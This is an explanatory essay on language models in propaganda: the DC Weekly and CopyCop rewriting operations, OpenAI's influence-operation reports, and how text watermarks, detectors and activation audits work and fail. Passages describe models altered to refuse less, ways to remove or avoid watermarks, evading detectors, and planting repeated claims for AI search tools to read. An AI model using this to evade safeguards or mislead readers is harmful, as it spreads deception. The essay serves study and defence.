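*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website that switched from copying news to having a language model rewrite it. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and an off-the-shelf page design. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, where several of the researchers work, exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The operators used it to pass off more than a dozen made-up stories as news, most of them about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

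The operators added other outlets' work because a news site with only a dozen stories would look suspicious. Until 20 September 2023 they copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the Gateway Pundit, a fiercely partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. They sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. From that date they used a language model to rewrite the articles. One piece from the first day still included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions might not be those of Fox News.

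The new versions kept the facts, people, quotations and pictures from the originals. Other leftover notes show that the operators had told the model what slant to use. One note described a cynical tone toward the US government and NATO, and another described the article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump over Democrats and Joe Biden. This resembles the reframing that Chen and colleagues had tried to automate two years earlier, but the operators did it by prompting a general-purpose model.

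The model also gave them a wider choice of sources. When they copied articles, they had to rely on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could take a report from a mainstream outlet, or one in Russian, and add the slant. They also chose articles by having the model score each candidate for importance. A Fox News article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75.

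Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts and analysed the 22,889 from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier earlier months | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
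| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The last four rows compare June with October, and give a classifier's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fits the description. Entropy comes from a topic model, a program that estimates what share $p_i$ of an article belongs to each of 28 topics:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.29 corresponds to an article that is about 91.5 percent on one topic and 8.5 percent on another, and 0.45 corresponds to a split of about 83.5 to 16.5 percent.

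The average entropy of individual articles rose by about 55 percent, which mainly shows that each article mixed more topics. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the site covered a broader range of subjects, but a site that ran one article purely about each of the 28 topics would have an average entropy of zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

To find out whether the articles had become less convincing, the researchers surveyed 880 American adults. They used ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine, so that the change of subjects wouldn't affect the comparison. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. At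 least in this small sample, the model's articles were therefore about as persuasive as the partisan writing the operators used to copy.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Output jumped at about the time the first leftover note appeared, so a slow trend is unlikely to explain the increase. But other changes in the same weeks could have contributed. For example, a bigger budget in September might have paid for both the model and more staff. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such internal changes.

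The site had published less in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have made the rise look larger, so the researchers used the busier period before that. Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave every news site more violence to report, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the model may have rated them as more important. A story about a threat to police officers also scored 75.

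The study would be stronger with a comparison site, a similar outlet that never adopted a model. If such a site had increased its output by half over the same months, the model could account for only about a 1.6-fold increase in DC Weekly's output (2.4 divided by 1.5). The researchers counted DC Weekly's articles and tested some of them on paid participants, but did not measure how many people read the site.

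### CopyCop

DC Weekly belonged to a larger network, which the security company Recorded Future named CopyCop and described in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The network included sites with names such as the Miami Chronicle and the London Crier. Some shared a security certificate with DC Weekly, and a server that counted visitors to DC Weekly also tracked eleven other sites. Recorded Future's analysts linked the network to John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, and judged that it was probably run from Russia. Dougan said he owned the new sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

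CopyCop and Storm-1516 are names for much the same activity. In June 2024 Recorded Future wrote only that some of CopyCop's articles resembled Storm-1516's, but by September 2025 it used both names for one network.

By the end of March 2024 the network had published a total of more than 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's. The sites posted automatically about once an hour, and many articles were rewritten from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model to take a conservative slant against President Emmanuel Macron's government.

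The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024) compares the total with a boast by Oleg Kalugin, a former general in the KGB, the Soviet security service. He said the KGB placed nearly 5,000 pieces in newspapers at home and abroad during 1981. The comparison overstates CopyCop's reach, because a newly registered website, unlike a newspaper, has no existing readers.

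The network expanded after Recorded Future published its findings on 9 May 2024. Over the next three days, the operators registered nearly all of 120 new sites, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They invented 1,041 journalists for these sites, ten for most of them, and could rewrite and publish a real outlet's article within a day. The visitor-counting software had helped to expose them, so they left it off the new sites and lost their detailed record of who was reading.

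A year later the network had grown again. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 200 new sites that year, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election. Most of the 200 posed as French outlets. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Adding a language is cheap with a model because the operators don't have to hire people to write in it.

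### Prompting or fine-tuning?

The instructions left in the articles show that the operators slanted news mainly by prompting. They seem to have relied on OpenAI's models in 2024, but by 2025 they were very probably running open-weight models on their own servers. Recorded Future thinks these were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other people had altered to refuse fewer requests. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have linked the servers' funding to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

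The evidence for fine-tuning on slanted news is a remark by Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that no good model existed for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune models "originally trained in the West". This shows that he wanted to fine-tune a model, but Recorded Future presents no evidence that TASS agreed, that he trained such a model or that any CopyCop article came from one.

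The altered Llama models blur the distinction a little, because their weights had been changed. But the changes were meant to make the models more likely to follow instructions, and the operators still had to ask for a slant. A June 2025 article about a supposed Russian attack plan ended with generated comments on the rewrite. Another article, from February 2025, included a generated note that the model's knowledge cutoff was January 2023.

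Such mistakes may result from leaving commercial providers. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future suspects that this is why the operators struggled to get output in the format they needed. The operators also probably used small models, with 8 billion parameters, and the open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable.

There is probably no documented fine-tuning because a prompt is enough for this work, and the operators can change it for each site and country. Price can't be the reason, since training on a small slanted dataset costs a few dollars. TASS articles might also have worked poorly as training data for Dougan, because plain partisan text had little effect on Llama3-8B when Agiza and colleagues trained the model on it.

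### Which stories spread

In June 2024 Recorded Future found that CopyCop's AI-generated articles had "little to no amplification on social media". Stories that people had probably written, often with a fake video, did much better. The London Crier, for instance, claimed in April 2024 that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a home of King Charles, and one post about it had more than 250,000 views in a day. Other targeted stories had fewer views, with about 13,000 for a video about a student who had supposedly died in French police custody and about 2,700 for one that accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian company.

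The pattern was similar in 2025. Recorded Future reported that the network's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement from real users. But of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried such a story or received a mention on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news.

The rewritten articles may still have been useful to the operators. Somebody who follows a link to a story about Zelensky's yachts finds a front page full of news about sport and the weather, and may trust the site more as a result. Wack and colleagues think the articles' main purpose was to build this trust. If so, the number of people who read them is a poor measure of their value. Researchers could test for this effect by showing people the same planted story on a full site and on an almost empty one. The survey by Wack and colleagues asked how credible the site seemed, but did not make this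 comparison.

### The campaigns that OpenAI found

OpenAI bans accounts that it links to influence operations and publishes reports on the operations. It grades their reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2020. The scale runs from 1, for activity that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that call for violence or provoke a policy response. A campaign reaches 4 when it gets into the mainstream media, and 5 when prominent people amplify it.

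The first five operations that OpenAI reported, in May 2024, came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. None scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Most later ones also had little reach. Stop News, for example, ran a supposed African news outlet. OpenAI found that the outlet's main X account had 172 followers in August 2025 and that none of its posts had been shared more than four times. The outlet's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anybody had shared them.

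Larger follower counts can be misleading. Another fake outlet, Focus Lens News, had 17,000 followers on X, but its account dated from 2014 and had been inactive under a different name for nearly ten years. OpenAI suspects that the operators took it over.

In June 2026 OpenAI described Chinese campaigns, one of which tried to stir up opposition to data centres in the United States. It found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral on this subject, because it is raising money to build data centres.

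A Russian operation in 2026 did slightly better by promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's website listed real experts who had never heard of it, and that much of its research appeared to be copied. ChatGPT wrote social media posts for the operation and removed traces of Russian from their English. Few of the posts got many views. Brandt thinks AI is speeding up such operations without transforming them.

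The ratings were higher in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. It describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists.

| Operation | Breakout rating |
|---|---|
| Five operations reported in May 2024 | none above 2 |
| Focus Lens News | low end of 2 |
| Chinese campaigns, June 2026 | 1 and 2 |
| International Burke Institute | low end of 3 |
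| CopyCop's targeted stories (rated by Recorded Future) | usually 3 or 4, at least once 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists, articles | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists, social media comments | 2 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

The Russian campaign, which received OpenAI's highest rating so far, made little use of machine-slanted news. Its operators controlled a research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre hired local people who wrote much of its published material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to draft fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a recording that circulated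 during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

The Iranian campaign is closer to slanted news. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. DC Weekly published that many in an average day, but one of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anybody noticed.

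Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told the American broadcaster NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles sound authentic enough for real outlets to publish, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But one of the articles appeared in the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

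OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It finds that operations that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. This finding partly reflects the scale, which gives a 4 to operations that get into the mainstream media. The rating doesn't measure how many people read or believed an article, and Johnson notes that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or reactions.

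### Gains for the operators

An operator can profit from a campaign that persuades nobody. The Iranian activity looked to OpenAI like the work of a company running a campaign for a paying client, though OpenAI could not identify the company. Both the Iranian and Russian groups used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which was the Russian group's main use of it. The Russian operators sent their reports to an unknown superior and took credit in them for some events they had nothing to do with.

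Contractors need to show results, and the number of articles published is easy to report. This may be one reason operations keep producing text that few people read. It also makes an operator's own claims of success poor evidence, and OpenAI warns against taking such claims at face value.

The public record is incomplete. OpenAI can monitor only people who use its services, so it loses sight of operations that move to their own servers, as CopyCop has. Analysts found CopyCop partly because its operators had left instructions in their articles. More careful operators would be harder to find, so the known cases are likely to be clumsier than the unknown ones. It is less clear whether they are also less successful, because a campaign that reaches a large audience is more likely to be noticed.

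### Supply, demand and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) predicted in *Misinformation reloaded* that cheap machine-written text would have little effect on how much false information people take in, because demand limits consumption far more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, read most of them and could already find as many as they wanted. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

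Readers' attention is also limited. If DC Weekly's audience had stayed the same size while its output rose 2.4-fold, each article would have had, on average, 42 percent as many readers as before. Simon, Altay and Mercier conclude that the hard part of spreading misinformation is reaching people, which a language model does little to help with.

They apply similar reasoning to quality. Most people mainly read a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see a better-written false story. Reliable outlets can also use AI to improve their work. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

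The record since then mostly supports them. Almost no one read CopyCop's rewritten articles, and most of the operations that OpenAI has exposed had little reach. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) review the 2024 elections and find that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

But the argument is about misinformation, and much slanted news is accurate. A study that counts visits to sites known for false stories will miss a true but one-sided article in an ordinary outlet. The Iranian operators got their articles into outlets that already had readers, which required prose that an editor would accept. A model could supply that prose, so better writing helped with distribution in this case, although the campaign was small and its effect on readers is unknown.

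A large supply of text can also help an operation survive. Wack and colleagues note that the people behind DC Weekly quickly set up similar sites after the BBC exposed it. Each new site needs a front page full of news to pass for a real outlet, and a model can write that in hours. The operators then have somewhere to publish their next invented story, but they still rely on influencers and other Russian networks to spread it.

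Simon, Altay and Mercier based their case mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets, and they accept that the effects might be worse elsewhere. CopyCop targets such places with sites in Swahili and stories about Moldova and Armenia. Recorded Future thinks that Russian networks can do more damage in countries that fewer researchers watch, but the lack of attention also makes it hard to tell whether they have.

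The researchers also set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods. Conversations with chatbots have since shifted people's opinions in large experiments, but no operation described here is known to have slanted a widely used assistant by altering its weights.

Operators can also try to influence an assistant from outside by publishing text for it to find, and Dougan has said he wants to do this. An AI system that searches the web might read the same claim on several CopyCop sites and treat them as independent confirmation. This kind of propaganda depends less on human attention, because software can read thousands of articles that no person would open. Recorded Future describes the tactic as a risk but does not estimate how often it succeeds. It urges companies not to index known Russian sources, but a company can block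 a site only after somebody has identified it.

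## Can machine-reframed text be watermarked or detected?

Software can often recognise a whole article as machine-written from a watermark or from its style. A single reframed sentence inside a human-written article is usually too short for either method to detect, and neither method measures slant.

Chen and colleagues asked for reframed sentences to be marked but did not specify what kind of mark to use. The mark could be a record the rewriting tool keeps, a watermark in the wording, or a label that a detector assigns afterwards.

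### Records of origin

A company that runs a model can store everything the model writes and later check a suspicious text against that record. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that this requires scale and coordination, and that it threatens privacy because the company has to keep every user's conversations.

A signed record needs no central store. The tool computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and whether it has changed since. The record can also give an editor more information than any other kind of mark, because it can include the original sentence and the frame the user asked for. An editor in Millbrook could see, for example, that a tool had turned a sentence about road deaths into one about fines.

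But the record is separate from the text, so someone who copies the paragraph into an email leaves the record behind. Changing even one comma also breaks the match between them. A missing record doesn't show that a machine wrote the text, because most human writing has no record either.

### A watermark in the wording

A watermark stays in the text when somebody copies it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. Before the model picks each token, the program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" one. It then adds a small bonus to the raw score of every green token. The program makes a new split for each token, so no fixed set of words reveals the watermark.

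A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If green tokens have half of the probability, the bonus raises their share to 88 percent. But if a red token has a 99 percent probability, it is still chosen at least 93 percent of the time. The watermark therefore builds up mostly where several words would fit, since the bonus rarely changes the next word when it is obvious, as in the middle of a name.

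To test a text, software with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If $G$ is that count, $T$ the number of tokens and $g$ the share expected by chance, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1 - g)}}$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if $z$ is above 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. With $g = 0.5$:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | $z$ |
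|---|---|---|---|
| Short article | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| One sentence | 25 | 16 | 1.4 |
| One sentence with a stronger watermark | 25 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Human article containing that stronger sentence | 600 | 307.5 (expected) | 0.6 |

The short article and the first sentence have almost the same share of green tokens, but only the article passes. Tossing a coin 25 times gives at least 16 heads about 11 percent of the time. For a given share of green tokens, $z$ grows with the square root of the length, so doubling $z$ takes four times as many tokens.

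The stronger sentence, with 20 green tokens, matches the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured. Their 200-token continuations of news-like web text averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected the watermark in 98.4 percent of the continuations. A typical sentence at that rate still scores below 4.

The watermark can be detected in some short texts. The researchers show a 36-token output with 28 green tokens where chance would give 9, for a $z$ of 7.4. The model was free to choose its words in that example, but a model that reframes a news sentence faithfully has to keep the names, figures and quotations, which leaves fewer places for the watermark.

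An editor also wouldn't know which sentence to test. Testing the whole article weakens the evidence, as the last row of the table shows. Testing its 24 sentences one by one, with a threshold low enough to catch 16 green tokens out of 25, would wrongly flag two or three of the 23 human-written sentences.

The test can also raise more false alarms than the theory predicts. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark* (2023) reports that the test flagged 12 out of 500 unmarked texts, or 2.4 percent, at a threshold that should have flagged 1 percent. Repetition is one possible cause. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", each repeat of the name adds a green token to an article's count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

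### SynthID-Text

Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot, and by October 2024 it was marking the responses of millions of users. Dathathri and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind. (Sumanth Dathathri also led the 2019 work on steering GPT-2 as it writes.)

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It combines the last four tokens with a secret key to set up several random scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them. In each pair, the candidate that scores higher under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

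Software detects the watermark by averaging the scores of the tokens in a text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. The winner of a match has a score of 1 three times out of four if the two candidates are different tokens, but only half the time, as in unmarked text, if they are the same token. Predictable words therefore add no evidence of the watermark, as with the green list.

Averaged over the random scores, each token is as likely to be chosen as it would be without the tournament, so the watermark shouldn't make the writing worse. Google checked this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant.

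### Rewriting and self-hosting

A detector has to recreate the random choices from the tokens in the text, so editing one token can also change the list for the next. Light editing still does little to weaken the watermark in a long text. In a simplified version of the green-list method where all 1,000 tokens start out green, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a $z$ of 6.3. Translation or a thorough paraphrase replaces far more of the tokens, and the number of green tokens falls toward what chance would produce. Reframing an article is a thorough rewrite, so a model that doesn't watermark its output will probably weaken the watermark in any article it reframes.

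Both watermarks also depend on the program that picks the tokens, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose a program that leaves the watermark out. CopyCop's operators moved to open-weight models on their own servers, so they could have generated text with no watermark to remove.

Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, alter only the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into token scores. The altered layer favours one of a fixed set of green lists depending on what the passage is about, so a paraphrase tends to call up the same list. To test a text, the developer compares how probable each token is under the marked model and under the original:

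$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{p_{\text{original}}(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}$$

After another model paraphrased the outputs, the test still detected 91 percent of those from Llama-2-7B and 79 percent of those from Mistral-7B, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* lists four common ways in which people modify a model after downloading it. These are storing its weights less precisely, deleting some of them, merging it with another model, and fine-tuning it. According to Bakshi and colleagues, that 2025 study found that no existing watermark withstood all such changes. OpenStamp does better, but fine-tuning remains a problem. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested it again in November:

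| Study | Change to the marked model | Outputs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Bakshi and colleagues | Weights stored in 4 or 8 bits | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Trained to follow instructions, then tested on news-like text | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Trained to follow instructions, then tested on answers to instructions | 70% |
| Shekhar and colleagues | Weights stored in 8 bits, or 30% of them deleted | 86–95% |
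| Shekhar and colleagues | 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text | 29% and 12% (two models) |

The first three rows are for Llama-2-7B. Shekhar and colleagues scored texts of only 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the original study, which makes detection harder and may account for part of the gap. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes another weight-based watermark, which retained 70 percent detection after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37 percent after 1,500, at a looser false-alarm rate of 5 percent. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a method that survived every kind of merging its developers tried.

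Slanting a model takes much less training than these tests used. Bakshi and colleagues tried to erase the watermark by fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text (2,500 steps), whereas Graham and colleagues slanted GPT-4.1 with about 183,000 tokens. A watermark might therefore survive a partisan fine-tune, but neither OpenStamp study tested this.

OpenStamp can't protect models that are already public. A model's developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anybody who has both the original and the watermarked weights can subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. The weights of GPT-2 and the Llama 3 models that CopyCop probably used have been public for years.

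### Detectors

A detector looks for signs of machine writing without the developer's help, so it is the only option for text from an unmarked model. Early detectors performed poorly on text from fine-tuned models. In 2019 the Middlebury team used Grover, a news model by Zellers and colleagues, to detect text from the team's four extremist GPT-2 models. Solaiman and colleagues report that it missed most of the output, although it was nearly 100 percent accurate on human text. The sample was small. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model as the detector, accuracy fell less, to 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

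The Middlebury researchers argued that a detector with so few false alarms is still useful against a network of accounts. If it wrongly flags only one human post in 10,000, then 20 flags among a network's 1,000 posts would be strong evidence of machine-written text. They would not be if it wrongly flags one in 50, because 1,000 human posts would also produce about 20 flags.

Detectors have improved a great deal since. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues), published on 1 December 2026, compared detectors on 36,427 documents, including news, essays and fiction. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

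The researchers also separated a document's prose from its ideas, by which they mean what its author decided to say. On a sample of 860 documents, these are the shares for which each system correctly named the writer of the prose:

| Ideas from | Prose by | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| AI | Human | 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
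| AI | AI | 96.5% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| Human | AI | 81.2% | 79.6% | not scored |

The last row has the lowest scores, and it comes closest to reframing, where a model rewrites a reporter's article. Some of the misses are understandable, because the tests count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in one set the lightest edits changed only about 2 percent of the words. Pangram uses a stricter definition of AI editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents.

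*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* uses a finer scale of AI involvement. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with human texts, including 600 BBC articles, and made three kinds of versions: lightly polished, freely restructured by a model that kept the facts, and fully generated. Most reframing belongs in the middle group. After another program paraphrased the texts, a detector trained only on ordinary examples confused the polished versions with the restructured ones, while the fully generated versions remained easier to tell apart.

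### False alarms on mixed text

Most detectors have a "mixed" verdict for text that is part human and part machine, and it is less reliable than a verdict of "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a test of two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely labeled these essays "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted as accusations. An investigator looking for reframed news would have to use the "mixed" verdict or miss many cases.

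Detectors also flag light machine editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent, while neither flagged any of the unedited originals. The researchers treat these flags as false positives because the edits followed the usual guidelines. The detectors correctly identified machine involvement, but an editor using them to find reframed articles would get many articles in which a machine had only corrected the grammar.

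Current news is also harder than the benchmarks. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 articles published after the release of all the models they tested. The models flagged between 0.5 and 5 percent of those that Pangram considered human. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so some of the flags may be correct. The difference matters a great deal, however. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-reframed and a detector catches 80 of them:

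| False-positive rate | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 99% |
| 0.5% | about 50 | 62% |
| 5% | 495 | 14% |

Detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 of 500 newspaper articles as human-written, though an earlier version of Pangram had labeled all 500 AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both detectors on 105 articles from sites known for machine-made content. If a machine wrote all of those articles, each detector missed about 30 percent of them.

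Deliberately disguising the text lowers detection rates much further. The detectors found fewer than 4 percent of the machine-written abstracts after a program designed to make text look human had rewritten them. Detectors also performed poorly on the paraphrased campaign posts in the experiment by Dash and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues' method puts a machine-written passage inside a human article, which is even harder to detect. OpenAI's best GPT-2 detector needed about 70 words to reach 90 percent accuracy, and many news sentences have fewer than 30. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests whether software can find passages filled in by a model in otherwise human-written Chinese text. When the model had filled in only one short passage, one of the two systems tested tended to miss the change of author altogether.

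Cost is less of an obstacle. Checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, according to Desai and colleagues. The campaign in the earlier example would spend about $30 to generate 1,000 articles with a model, so a platform using GPT-6.1 Sol can check text for about as much as a propagandist pays to produce it.

Platforms can also check metadata, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an IP address. Solaiman and colleagues recommended this because they expected machine writing to become too similar to human writing for text detectors to be enough on their own. Analysts similarly traced much of CopyCop through technical links between its sites.

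### Looking for the slant itself

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not flag any of the three Millbrook reports if people had written them, but it would flag a fair summary that a model wrote for an editor. It also would have found nothing on DC Weekly before September 2023, when the site was copying its slanted articles from human writers.

Identifying who supplied the ideas comes a little closer to detecting a frame, since choosing what to emphasise is part of deciding what to say. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source correctly 97 percent of the time in the test by Desai and colleagues. But knowing whether the ideas came from a human or a machine doesn't reveal the slant, because either can favour any side.

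Tools that look for frames directly make many more mistakes than tools that detect machine-written text. Kimi K2.6, for example, labeled most of Liu's unslanted articles as slanted, while Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. One reason is that people can determine who wrote a text by checking how it was produced, but they often disagree about whether it is slanted.

Comparing an article with its source is more promising, because it replaces a judgment about one text with a list of differences. A tool could break both versions into facts and show which ones the rewrite dropped or moved. The reporters' notes on the Millbrook cameras contain seven main facts:

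| Fact | Economic report | Legality report | Crime report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 vote | yes | yes | yes |
| 40 cameras | yes | no | yes |
| $2.1 million cost | yes | no | no |
| $3 million a year in fines | yes | no | no |
| Owner pays, whoever drove | no | yes | no |
| Judge struck down a similar rule | no | yes | no |
| 11 deaths | no | no | yes |

The table identifies the frames without anyone having to decide which report is fair. An editor could use it to ask why the deaths had disappeared. The table requires the original text, which a newspaper has for its own rewrites but a reader usually doesn't. Investigators can sometimes find the source, as they did for DC Weekly. When they can't, they can compare an article with other coverage of the same event, but a missing fact may only mean that the reporter didn't know it. The comparison also misses loaded words, since "fines" and "a cash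 grab" can refer to the same fact.

### Auditing the model

Someone who suspects that a model has been slanted can examine the model instead of its articles. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, even when the text is about something else.

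They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and recorded the activations $h$ of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference at each position $j$ over the $N$ texts $x_i$:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i) \right)$$

The result is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so the researchers translated it into words. In one method, they inserted the difference into the model's processing of a short prompt and looked at which tokens it then predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". They also added an amplified version of the difference while the fine-tuned model was writing. When they asked the financial-advice model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote a pitch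 for high-growth stocks.

Next they gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The training sets included false facts, bad medical advice and a word-guessing game.

| What the agent had | Identified the general aim | Identified the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the models, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

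Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by keeping that theme active all the time. In support of this, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training text and made two of the three they tested better at predicting ordinary text.

The explanation also suggests how a trace can disappear. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as narrow text, the agents could no longer identify the aim on average, and using fewer training examples also weakened the trace. Political slant may therefore be hard to detect, because it can take little slanted text to produce. Chen, He and colleagues moved a model's politics with a mix that was only about 2 percent slanted, and Graham and colleagues needed 200 examples or fewer. None of the 33 models had been trained to lean toward a party,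 and a trace might show that the training text was about taxation without showing which side it favoured.

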